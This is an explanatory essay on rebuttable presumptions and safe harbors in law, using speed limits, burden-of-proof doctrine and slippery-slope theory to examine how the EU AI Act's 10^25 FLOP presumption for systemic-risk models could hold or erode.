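# Rebuttable presumptions and safe harbors as hybrids of rules and standards

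## What rebuttable presumptions and safe harbors are, and how they can erode

Rebuttable presumptions and safe harbors tie a legal result to an easily checked fact, such as a speed or a market share, but leave part of the question open to argument. This fact is called the trigger. A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from the trigger unless the affected party shows that it is wrong in their case. A safe harbor is a defined set of conduct that the law treats as compliant, with a vaguer test for everything outside it. Both devices are common in tax, competition, employment and traffic law, and legislators have recently used them to regulate artificial intelligence. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the count of arithmetic steps).

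Legal theorists class these devices as hybrids, because each combines the two basic forms of legal norm, the rule and the standard.

### Rules, standards and a speed limit

A rule's content is set before anyone acts, while a standard leaves its content to whoever judges the case afterwards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes a rule as a determinate legal result that follows from one or more triggering facts. Under its example, a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, driving faster is enough to break the law. "Drive safely" is a standard. The California Legislature has a version of it that forbids any speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent" given the weather, the visibility, the traffic, and the surface and width of the road.

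The 65 limit penalizes a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road at dawn but allows another to do 60 in fog. A court applying the standard can judge both drivers correctly, but neither of them knows beforehand where liability begins, and the court has to hear evidence about the conditions in every case.

The California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 22351* joins the two. A speed above certain posted limits is "prima facie" unlawful (unlawful on first appearance) unless the driver establishes by competent evidence that it was safe at that time and place. A speed below the limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves it unsafe. The speedometer reading therefore determines who has to prove what, but does not by itself decide the case.

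Deleting the words that let a prosecutor prove a slow speed unsafe would turn the lower half of that section into a safe harbor. A driver at 24 in a 25 zone could then never be convicted, even in fog. If the upper half were deleted too, a driver at 26 would face only the general "reasonable or prudent" test, with no presumption against him. A safe harbor protects people inside the line and leaves everyone else's position unchanged, whereas a presumption puts people past the line at a disadvantage.

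### Sure shipwrecks, and why a safe harbor is not a bright line

In *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, the legal scholar Susan Morse (2016) calls the reverse of a safe harbor a sure shipwreck. The law treats a defined set of conduct as unlawful and applies a standard to the rest. For example, a traffic law might treat any speed above 90 as unsafe and let courts judge slower speeds. Morse's larger claim is that safe harbors and sure shipwrecks give people different incentives.

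*Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion* (Stumpff Morrison, 2013) uses the plainer name "unsafe harbor" and recommends drafting statutes with both devices. The legislature writes a vague default standard and then specifies the outcome for the situations most likely to come up, which produces a kind of case law in advance. The legislature does not have to foresee everything, as the drafter of a complete code would, and judges face fewer hard cases than they would under a standard alone.

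Conduct that crosses a bright line is unlawful, but conduct outside a safe harbor may still be lawful, because the legislature has left it to be judged under the standard. People often miss this difference. *The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse 2025) argues that safe harbors look modest but can harm those outside them, especially where intermediaries such as employers or school administrators apply them. These intermediaries want to save on monitoring, dislike risk, and answer to several groups at once.

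The University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* describes American examples from this work. More than a million employers a year use E-Verify, a federal service for checking a new employee's right to work. An employer who has used it escapes penalties even if the worker later turns out to be ineligible. Workers whom the database does not confirm can still prove their eligibility in other ways, perhaps with a green card, but some employers may refuse everyone without a match, including people whose names were misspelled. In the 1990s, the US Department of Education offered to consider a college sports program nondiscriminatory if its shares of male and female athletes were close to those of the student body. Some colleges met the target partly by cutting men's wrestling and gymnastics teams.

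In 2004, the Texas state education agency told school districts that they would not trigger an audit flag if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrollment. The assurance did not make a higher share unlawful. Over the following decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, and the agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. The figures include no comparison state, but a fall to within 0.1 percentage points of the published threshold is hard to attribute to coincidence. Morse chose all three cases because they show harm, so they establish that a hybrid can become a rule in practice without a change to its text, but not how often this happens to safe harbors.

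### A scale from conclusive presumption to mere factor

Rules and standards are the two ends of a range of legal forms. Cass Sunstein's 1995 article *Problems with Rules* also lists presumptions, factors, guidelines, principles and analogies. Wilson (1995), in *Surveying the Forms of Doctrine on the Bright Line-Balancing Test Continuum*, arranges a similar collection by "ruleness", meaning how far a form makes results predictable and limits later discretion. At the rigid end Wilson puts the US Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which all but eliminated Congress's power to veto executive decisions without passing a law. At the loose end is *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), where the Court upheld special prosecutors because they did not "impermissibly undermine" executive power, a test that Justice Scalia refused to regard as law at all. Exceptions, "escape hatches" and multi-factor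 tests lie in between.

A driver who passes a 35 mph sign at 45 illustrates the range from rules to standards. Under a conclusive presumption, the driver loses whatever the evidence, so the presumption is in effect a rule. Under a rebuttable presumption, the driver loses unless the contrary evidence meets a required threshold. If the limit is only a factor, a court weighs the extra ten miles per hour along with the rain, the time of day and the traffic, and no one has a special duty to rebut the speeding evidence. Under a pure standard, the sign has no legal weight of its own.

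Wilson cautions that the ranking of these devices is somewhat arbitrary, because we can learn at least as much about a form's predictability from how judges apply it as from its wording.

### The two burdens of proof, and the quarrel between Thayer and Morgan

Rebuttable presumptions vary widely in how close they are to rules or to standards, and where a particular one falls depends on the law of proof. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and a party who fails to meet it loses the point without any weighing of evidence. The burden of persuasion is heavier, since the party who bears it must convince the decision-maker and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

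The rival accounts of which burden a presumption shifts are named after two American evidence scholars, James Bradley Thayer and Edmund Morgan. Suppose a landlord proves she mailed a notice, the law presumes that mailed letters arrive, and the tenant testifies that the notice never came. On Thayer's view, set out in his 1898 treatise, the presumption vanishes if a reasonable jury could accept this testimony, even if the actual jury does not believe it. The landlord must then persuade the jury that the notice arrived. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. On Morgan's view, from the 1930s, the presumption survives the testimony, and the tenant must persuade the jury that the notice probably never came. If the jurors cannot decide, the tenant wins under Thayer's view and loses under Morgan's.

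Lawmakers struggled to choose between Thayer's and Morgan's views when they drafted *Rule 301* of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. The advisory committee that wrote the first version sided with Morgan and rejected Thayer's bursting bubble because it gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. The House of Representatives agreed that Thayer's view was too weak but thought Morgan's too strong, so it proposed a compromise under which a contradicted presumption would still count as evidence for the jury to consider. The Senate committee called this ill-advised. California had repealed a similar provision after what the committee described as 93 troublesome years. Congress adopted the Senate's version, under which a presumption shifts the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion with the party who had it originally.

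Even after the presumption has dropped out, a judge may tell jurors that they may infer the presumed fact from the basic one, for instance, that a letter arrived because it was mailed. The judge may not tell them that they may presume it.

According to the evidence treatise section *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301*, courts and commentators read the federal rule as essentially Thayer's view, though Congress can still write a Morgan presumption into any particular statute. States choose their own approach, and the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* follows Thayer's model. California's speed law reads on its face more like Morgan's, because it requires the driver to "establish" that the speed was safe.

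The choice between Thayer's and Morgan's versions affects how rule-like a presumption is more than the trigger does. Under Thayer's, a driver or a company needs only one respectable piece of evidence to return to the ordinary standard, so the line does little more than determine who must produce evidence first. Under Morgan's, the driver or company also loses whenever the evidence is thin or evenly balanced. A statute can go further and require clear or compelling proof, in which case few parties will rebut the presumption and it comes close to a rule.

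The US Supreme Court once treated the difference between shifting the burden of production and shifting the burden of persuasion as constitutionally significant. In a 1910 derailment case, it upheld a Mississippi law that presumed negligence when a train injured someone, because the law only required the railroad to produce some evidence to the contrary. In 1929 it struck down a Georgia law that, after a collision at a crossing, required the railroad to prove it had taken care. The committee notes to *Rule 301* describe the two decisions as hard to reconcile, and cite a 1959 case as removing any doubt that a presumption may shift the burden of persuasion in civil cases.

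Regulatory presumptions seldom come before a jury. A company typically files its argument with an agency, which decides, subject to court review. Under the same statutory words, an agency can demand a great deal of proof if it is determined to maintain the presumption, or accept very little if it would rather avoid litigation.

### Four routes of erosion

A line erodes when it loses practical force, whether or not lawmakers relax its text. Erosion is the opposite of what happened in Texas, and it can occur in four ways.

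Decision-makers can erode a presumption or a rule by granting exceptions. A court accepts that the limit should not count against one driver, and then accepts the same for the next driver with a similar story. A presumption allows for this by design. A plain rule does not, but an authority can often exempt an applicant from it, which has much the same effect. Not every exception does damage. The philosopher of law Frederick Schauer, whom Wilson cites, characterized an exception as the intersection of two rules. An exception for ambulances fits that description well, because nobody can bargain over whether a family car is an ambulance. The worrying exceptions have open-ended criteria, which allow one success to become an argument in the next case.

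Courts and agencies can also narrow the scope of the law. They leave the number at 35 but hold that a private access road is not a "highway", or that a new kind of vehicle is not a "vehicle". The law then stops covering those cases without any rebuttal, so a count of successful rebuttals won't include them.

Regulated parties can also erode a presumption or safe harbor by engineering the facts that trigger it. A driver who slows to 34 has complied, but one who brakes for the camera and then speeds up again changes the measurement without reducing the danger. Similarly, a company might split one acquisition into two smaller ones, or a developer might arrange its training runs to keep the counted FLOP under the threshold. Any numerical trigger creates this incentive, whether in a plain rule or a hybrid. The incentive may be weaker under a presumption, since a party with a good case can argue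 the point openly.

Lastly, lawmakers or regulators can change the threshold itself, as when they raise a speed limit from 35 to 45. This is the only kind of erosion that always appears in the text of the rule.

A plain rule can erode in all of these ways too, so the fair comparison is between a hybrid and a rule as officials apply it in practice, including its exemptions.

### When an exception is not a failure

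Drafters choose a rebuttable presumption because they know that its trigger is an imperfect sign of what they care about. Suppose the law presumes that driving above the speed limit is unsafe, and that 20 of 100 drivers who exceed the limit were driving safely. A court that acquits those 20 is applying the presumption as its drafters intended. If it acquits 50, the presumption is eroding. It is also eroding if the court acquits the wrong 20, such as those who could afford lawyers, even though the acquittal rate is right. A low acquittal rate doesn't show that few drivers were safe, because safe drivers may simply pay the fine when proving their case would cost more. Whether the presumption is eroding depends on whether decision-makers accept rebuttals for reasons related to safety. By the same test, raising the limit erodes the presumption if the reason is that fined drivers complained, but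 not if engineers have widened the road.

In *Ferry v. Ramsey* (1928), the US Supreme Court considered a Kansas law that made bank directors personally liable for deposits they had accepted knowing that the bank was insolvent, and that treated the insolvency as prima facie evidence that they knew. Justice Holmes upheld the law because Kansas could have made the directors liable in every case, so a milder law could hardly be objectionable. Justice Sutherland, dissenting, answered that Kansas had not done so, and that a presumption needs a rational connection between the fact proved and the fact presumed. Holmes's reasoning treats a presumption as a relaxed form of a strict rule, in which the legislature allows rebuttals it could have refused, while Sutherland's treats it as an estimate that a sound rebuttal corrects. Sutherland's account suits most regulatory triggers better, because a legislature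 that picks a number as a proxy for danger has little reason to insist on it where the danger is absent.

Do rebuttable presumptions and safe harbors resist erosion as well as a plain rule does, or does the room they leave for argument lead to negotiated exceptions until the original line has no effect? When one of these devices has lasted and another has eroded, how much of the difference comes from the burden of proof, the choice of trigger and the body that decides?

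## The EU AI Act's presumption as written

The AI Act's presumption about large models is in Articles 51 and 52. Article 51 defines the category of general-purpose models with systemic risk and sets the compute threshold that triggers the presumption. Article 52 covers how a model enters the category and how its provider can contest the classification. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

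Any provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act exempts open-source developers from much of the usual documentation only if their model is not in the systemic-risk category, which gives them an extra reason to stay out of it.

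### Two ways into the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can enter the category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", as measured by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), or the Commission, the EU's executive, may decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the classification follows from that presumption.

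The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that it will. The provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has failed to show that the model presents no such risk for that reason. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision.

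A model below the threshold is not in a safe harbor, because the Commission can still designate it using criteria in an annex. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, gives examples of the criteria, including the size of the training data, the number of users and the tools the model can use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the supporting powers. The panel has to give reasons for an alert, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these provisions, can then request information or evaluate the model itself. As with the speed limit in California's law, the threshold determines who has to make the case, with the provider responsible above it and the authority below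 it.

Six months after a model is designated, its provider can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months later. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when this is necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art", and to add benchmarks and other indicators. A delegated act changes details of a law without a new bill having to pass through Parliament and Council. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of changes that could justify an amendment.

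In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened a duty to train staff in AI and banned certain systems that generate intimate images without consent, among many other changes. It amended no article between 50 and 56, so Articles 51 and 52 are unchanged.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. By April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although both experts and governments had urged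 one. Article 51 recognizes technical progress as a reason for changing the threshold, but not relief for local firms. The same increase could therefore either erode or maintain the presumption, depending on how the Commission justified it and where it set the new threshold.

### From estimate to decision

Suppose a provider plans a language model with 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and wants to train it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the usual formula for large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

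training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. For this model the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

The provider could instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one example, the Commission assumes that a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second runs at half that speed. At that rate, the planned training would take about 21 million chip-hours.

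The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the provider must add any other compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If it generates 100 private synthetic text samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out compute for safety testing, exploratory research, and training auxiliary models that score the main model's answers. In distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an existing parent model, it may also leave out the compute used to train the parent.

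The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgment. This margin makes no difference here, since 30% less than 3.8 × 10^25 is still about 2.7 × 10^25, but it matters for estimates close to the threshold. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 has no reason yet to notify, even though a true figure 30% higher would be over the threshold, at 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission therefore expects providers with estimates below it to keep monitoring their compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

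The notice can fall due before a model reaches the threshold. According to Recital 112, companies allocate computing resources in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will cross it. The European Commission concludes that providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins and notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. The model in the example would cross the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training, but the two weeks run from the estimate. The notice must state the estimate to two significant digits and describe the method used.

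A provider that wants to contest the classification submits its arguments with this notice, possibly before the model exists. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the data, the training techniques and the tools they expect the model to use.

The provider must comply from the moment the model meets the condition, including while the Commission considers these arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can see the file and respond. A rejection confirms the classification. An acceptance frees the provider from these duties only from the day it learns of the decision, so a slower decision shortens the relief. If a model will be commercially useful for a year and the decision takes eight months, the provider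 gets four months of relief in return for the cost of preparing the case. Some providers with good arguments may therefore not submit them.

An accepted rebuttal is also provisional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Even without such a change, the Commission can later designate the model under the annex criteria.

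A provider that does not notify the Commission takes a bigger risk. The Commission can still designate the model, and the duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

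### What the provider has to prove

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, but to rebut the presumption under Article 52, the provider must show that the model presents no systemic risk. The European Commission connects the two through the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that shows its model lacks those capabilities has therefore shown that the model presents no systemic risk.

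A provider can also concede that its model has the capabilities but deny that it poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider to argue that a model presents no systemic risk "for other reasons". But the guidelines exclude the most obvious reason, that the provider has already made the model safe. The Commission considers that a model still poses systemic risks even if its provider filters dangerous answers, and the provider must still assess and reduce those risks continuously. The filters count toward meeting those duties but do not remove them. The guidelines give no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed.

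The exclusion of safety measures matters for the question of erosion because it rules out the most natural bargain, in which an authority under pressure might release a company from a legal category in return for promises of good behavior. This depends on the Commission keeping to its guidelines.

How much proof the provider needs is less clear. The Commission's guidelines give it the "burden of adducing evidence", which sounds like the lighter burden of production. If that were the only burden, the presumption would work as Thayer thought presumptions should, and one respectable set of benchmark results would rebut it. But the rest of the wording is much stricter. Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" its point, and the Commission asks whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a test that appears in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on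 the largest online platforms. A provider with mixed benchmark results has not met that test, so it loses, as it would under Morgan's view. It might lose even if the evidence slightly favored it.

Article 52 obliges the Commission to reject a provider's arguments when they are insufficiently substantiated *and* the provider has not demonstrated its point. Read literally, this duty does not cover a provider whose evidence is solid but does not settle the matter. The "manifestly" test in the guidelines would lead to rejection in that case, but the guidelines are not law.

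### Companies that modify another company's model

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it on its own data, becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission set another compute threshold for this, under which a modifier normally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects few modifications to meet this threshold at present.

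If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, and the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission substitutes a third of the general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model in the example would therefore become a provider if it lacked the original figure, but not if it knew it. Modifiers thus have a reason to ask the original developer for the figure, and the developer's answer can affect their legal position.

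Once a modifier of a systemic-risk model passes the one-third threshold, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and fulfill all the duties for its model.

Training split between companies can escape the test. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and another adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. It seems that neither has to notify. The first company has not crossed the threshold itself, and the second has used only 22% of the original compute, so it does not normally count as a provider. The Commission could still designate the model, or depart from a criterion that it calls "indicative". A single company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting up its training, because the Commission treats everything the company does to a model after the start of the main training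 run as development of the same model.

### A fixed line and a moving definition

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A fixed number therefore triggers a presumption about how a model compares with others. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that the required level will change as capabilities increase.

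Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the leading models use 2.4 × 10^25. Three years later, when the leaders use 6 × 10^26, another developer trains an identical model. Both models exceed the threshold and face the same presumption. The first developer used half as much compute as the leaders and would struggle to show that its model is not among the most advanced. The second used a fiftieth as much and can probably show this with benchmark results.

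The Commission has said that it will consider both how far a model's compute suggests that it is among the most advanced at the time of notification and how far that compute exceeds the threshold. These two considerations increasingly conflict as the leading models grow. At 3.8 × 10^25, the model in the earlier example is well over the threshold, which counts against its provider. But it used only about 6% as much compute as leaders at 6 × 10^26, which counts in the provider's favor. The guidelines do not specify which consideration matters more, though the definition itself refers only to the leaders.

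The word "exceptionally" becomes harder to apply as the most advanced models change. Suppose that, when the legislature set the threshold, 9 in 10 models above it were among the most advanced. Sound rebuttals would then be exceptions. If newer models advance until only 2 in 10 models above the threshold are still in that group, sound rebuttals would become the normal case. The Commission could grant most of them, and the 10^25 threshold would then do little more than require a filing. Or it could refuse sound rebuttals because they were no longer exceptional, which would turn the presumption into something close to a rule about compute. Raising the threshold would avoid both results, and Article 51 provides for this, but the Commission decides when.

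The advantage goes mainly to new models. A provider has to submit its arguments with the notification, and the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at that time. Article 52 gives the provider no express right to argue later that other models have overtaken its own, although a provider whose model the Commission designated individually can do so every six months. This difference is strange because two equally outdated models could have different chances of leaving the category depending on how they entered it.

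A provider could reply that Article 51 covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and that an outdated model no longer has them. The procedure in Article 52 supports the opposite reading. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

A successful rebuttal of this kind also may not show that the model has become less capable of causing harm. A model that could help someone plan a cyberattack when it was among the best in the world can still do so after better models appear. One could argue for exempting it anyway, because a weaker model adds little danger when stronger ones are widely available, and regulators should concentrate on the strongest. But the developers of the stronger models have legal duties to reduce those models' risks, and the developer of the exempted model would not. If that developer released it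 for anyone to download, a person whom the leading companies had blocked could use it instead.

Designation only partly solves this problem. Its capability test depends on high-impact capabilities, so it also changes as the leading models improve. The Commission can also designate a model because of its impact, but this would work better for an older model with very many users than for a dangerous one with few.

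The relative definition gives a mixed result on the test of whether decision-makers accept rebuttals for reasons related to safety. A rebuttal based on it would follow the Act's text exactly and would not need leniency from the Commission. But it could exempt a model that is still as dangerous as when the Act first covered it.

### Where a provider can bargain

Several parts of the presumption leave little room for interpretation. A provider can calculate the compute figure before training, and the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. The provider has two weeks to file and must make its case in that one filing, and contesting the presumption brings no delay.

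"Most advanced models" is a much looser term, because the Act does not specify how many models belong to this group or how close to the leader a model has to be. Article 51 provides for official benchmarks and indicators, but the Commission had adopted none when it issued the guidelines in July 2025. Without them, a provider can choose the tests on which its model looks weakest, and the Commission has to decide how much weight to give those tests.

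A company can also dispute whether its model is general-purpose. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text, but allows exceptions. In one of its examples, a system trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the definition. The same reasoning would apply to a narrow system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would have no presumption to rebut, so the case would not appear in a count of accepted rebuttals.

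Much of the discussion will probably happen in private. The AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation" with providers while they are training their models, especially models with systemic risk. This may help it learn of problems early, but it also lets a provider try out its arguments before filing anything. When the Commission accepts a rebuttal, it must give the provider its reasons, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines require it to publish them. The public list covers only models classified as having systemic risk, so outsiders cannot tell from a model's absence whether it was below the threshold, its provider failed to notify the Commission, or the Commission accepted a rebuttal. This secrecy makes it harder for one company to use another's success as a precedent, and for anyone else to notice if the Commission has become lenient.

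The guidelines do not bind providers, though the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. Some of the presumption's strictest features come from the guidelines, including the "manifestly" test and the refusal to consider safety measures. The Commission can amend or withdraw them on its own, without a delegated act. A provider can also ask the courts to reject them. If the Court of Justice held that "sufficiently substantiated arguments" defeat the presumption even when they do not "manifestly" call it into question, rebuttals would become easier without any change to Article 51 or 52.

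## What legal and economic theory predicts

Legal and economic theorists have given reasons to expect hybrids to outlast plain rules, and reasons to expect the opposite. Most concern incentives, such as who has to act before an exception can happen and how one company's success affects the next company's chances.

### Why the line might hold

Under a presumption, a party that crosses the threshold stays covered by default. If a provider never files arguments, or the European Commission takes a year to read them, the AI Act's duties apply throughout, so coverage doesn't depend on how fast the authority works or how well it is staffed. Under a pure standard, the authority would have to investigate each company before covering it, as the Commission must for models below the threshold. But if nobody updates the threshold, more harmless models cross it over time, and more companies have a sound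 case for rebutting the presumption.

The party that disputes the presumption pays for the dispute and usually knows the most about the facts. An AI developer, for example, has its own test results and training records, which an outside official would struggle to reconstruct. Contract theorists use the term "penalty default" for a harsh default that induces the better-informed party to reveal what it knows. A developer's silence can also be informative, because a developer with strong evidence against the presumption and heavy duties under it would normally have come forward.

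A plain rule provides no proper way to handle hard cases. An official who thinks the rule gives an absurd result can enforce it anyway, stretch a definition, press for an amendment or quietly do nothing. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013) compares doing nothing with granting a waiver, a formal release from a statutory requirement. US courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law in a single case, and the violator remains liable if the agency later decides to enforce it. A waiver makes the conduct lawful while it is in effect, and Barron and Rakoff think courts should be able to check it against the statute's purposes. An accepted rebuttal resembles a waiver because it removes one model from the category for a stated reason and leaves the threshold unchanged for all the others.

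The number may also be hard to change, even if nobody thinks it is exactly right. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon, because each expected the other to think of the same place and time. Schelling called these conspicuous solutions focal points and argued that bargainers settle on them too, since someone who gives up a round number has no obvious place to stop. If the Commission raised its threshold to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to accommodate one company, another could ask for 1.5 × 10^25. The next equally conspicuous threshold is 10^26, ten times the current one.

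Rebutting a presumption does not change its numerical threshold, so the threshold remains a focal point. But the AI Act's phrase "most advanced models" gives no obvious place to draw the line, and companies that cannot change the threshold may bargain over what the phrase means.

### How one exception leads to another

Slippery slope arguments support the opposite conclusion. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Volokh defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a decision you might support materially raises the probability that others will later make one you oppose. Requiring gun owners to register, for example, could make confiscation more likely in several ways. It makes confiscation easier, because the government then knows which houses have guns. It might also persuade people that owning a gun is a privilege, or give supporters of gun control political momentum.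 If it discourages people from buying guns, fewer voters will have a personal reason to oppose confiscation.

Some of these mechanisms have counterparts in the law of presumptions. The first company to rebut a presumption has to work out which evidence the authority will accept, and the second can copy it at lower cost. The first company also gains an interest in defending the ground on which it won. An official who has released one developer's aging model may feel it would be unfair to refuse a similar one.

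Volokh also argues that people rarely remember all the details of a series of decisions, so they look for a simple principle that the decisions share. US copyright law lets authors control their wording but not their facts or ideas, and the right of publicity lets celebrities control advertisements but not news reports. According to Volokh, some judges and commentators forget these limits and remember only the common element, that the government may restrict speech by calling something property. They then use that principle to justify restrictions that the original limits would have excluded.

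Careful drafting does not always prevent this. The US Supreme Court, in a case about a television station that broadcast a performer's entire act, expressly declined to decide whether a broader right of publicity was constitutional, but later readers treated the case as having decided that question. Similarly, a Commission decision that released one model because it was old, narrow and little used could be treated as authority for releasing old models in general.

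Volokh thinks the first few exceptions to a rule seldom do much harm. People still see it as a rule with rare exceptions, particularly if the exceptions share a compelling justification such as an emergency. The harm begins when observers can no longer find a principle behind the exceptions. By 1991 Justice Scalia thought that the requirement for police to get a warrant was "so riddled with exceptions that it was basically unrecognizable". Volokh suggests a rebuttable presumption against new exceptions, under which judges refuse them in close cases. This uses one hybrid to protect another, and assumes that judges will apply the presumption more firmly than the rule it protects.

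A slippery slope can also lead toward strictness. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that an intermediate position may collapse because it is too much work to apply. The Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test for obscenity so hard to apply. Something similar happened with a US tax on companies that move abroad. Congress exempted companies with "substantial business activities" in the new country. To decide which companies qualified, the Treasury first used a multi-factor test with a safe harbor, then a multi-factor test alone, and after ten years adopted a clear rule instead.

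Someone who favors a compromise may still reject it for fear of what it might lead to. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* calls the resulting loss the "slippery slope inefficiency". An authority might refuse a sound rebuttal for the same reason, which would protect the presumption but defeat the purpose of making it rebuttable.

### Repeat players and concentrated pressure

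A company that expects to deal with the same authority many times has more at stake than its current case. It can spend heavily on a minor application to establish a ground it can use later, and it can settle or withdraw cases that might go badly.

*Rules versus Standards*, a theoretical economics paper, describes a related incentive that arises when the regulator has to learn what compliance costs, which earlier work, notably by Louis Kaplow, assumed everyone knows. A company that is large relative to its market may then deliberately make a worse choice today to get softer regulation later. This can happen under a standard but not under a rule, because a rule's content is already final. A rebuttable presumption is partly vulnerable, since an AI developer cannot lower its past compute but can choose and run benchmarks in a way that makes its model look unimpressive.

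Officials deciding whether to release a company from coverage hear mostly from the company. It knows exactly what it would save, while the benefits of covering it are spread over people who may never learn of the case. A company that is wrongly covered can sue, but there may be nobody to complain when one is wrongly released. An official who wants to avoid trouble will therefore tend to favor release.

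Yet concentrated interests sometimes defend a bright-line rule. The Jones Act reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels, and the US government has temporarily waived it. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the law, complained that maritime groups were using every available tool to end the waiver, including a national advertising campaign. These groups profit directly from the law. No group has a comparable interest in defending the AI Act's threshold, except perhaps developers that already bear the duties and do not want a rival to escape them.

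The possibility of an exemption can weaken a rule even before anyone obtains one. A developer that expects a fair chance of exemption has less reason to hire safety staff before crossing the threshold. If it then builds a business that would be unprofitable under the full duties, the authority must either exempt the model or destroy the investment. A company cannot put this pressure on an authority that has no power to grant exemptions, although it can still lobby the legislature.

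### Whether an exception changes the rule

Frederick Schauer holds that adding an exception to a rule changes the rule. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, quotes his claim that a norm stops being a rule if the decision-maker may add exceptions when applying it, in light of everything relevant. Schauer would let a judge depart from a rule when the result is "so absurd, so preposterous" that it resembles an abuse of discretion. But he would not allow a departure merely because the rule fails to serve its purpose in a particular case, since a rule that yielded whenever that happened would have no force of its own.

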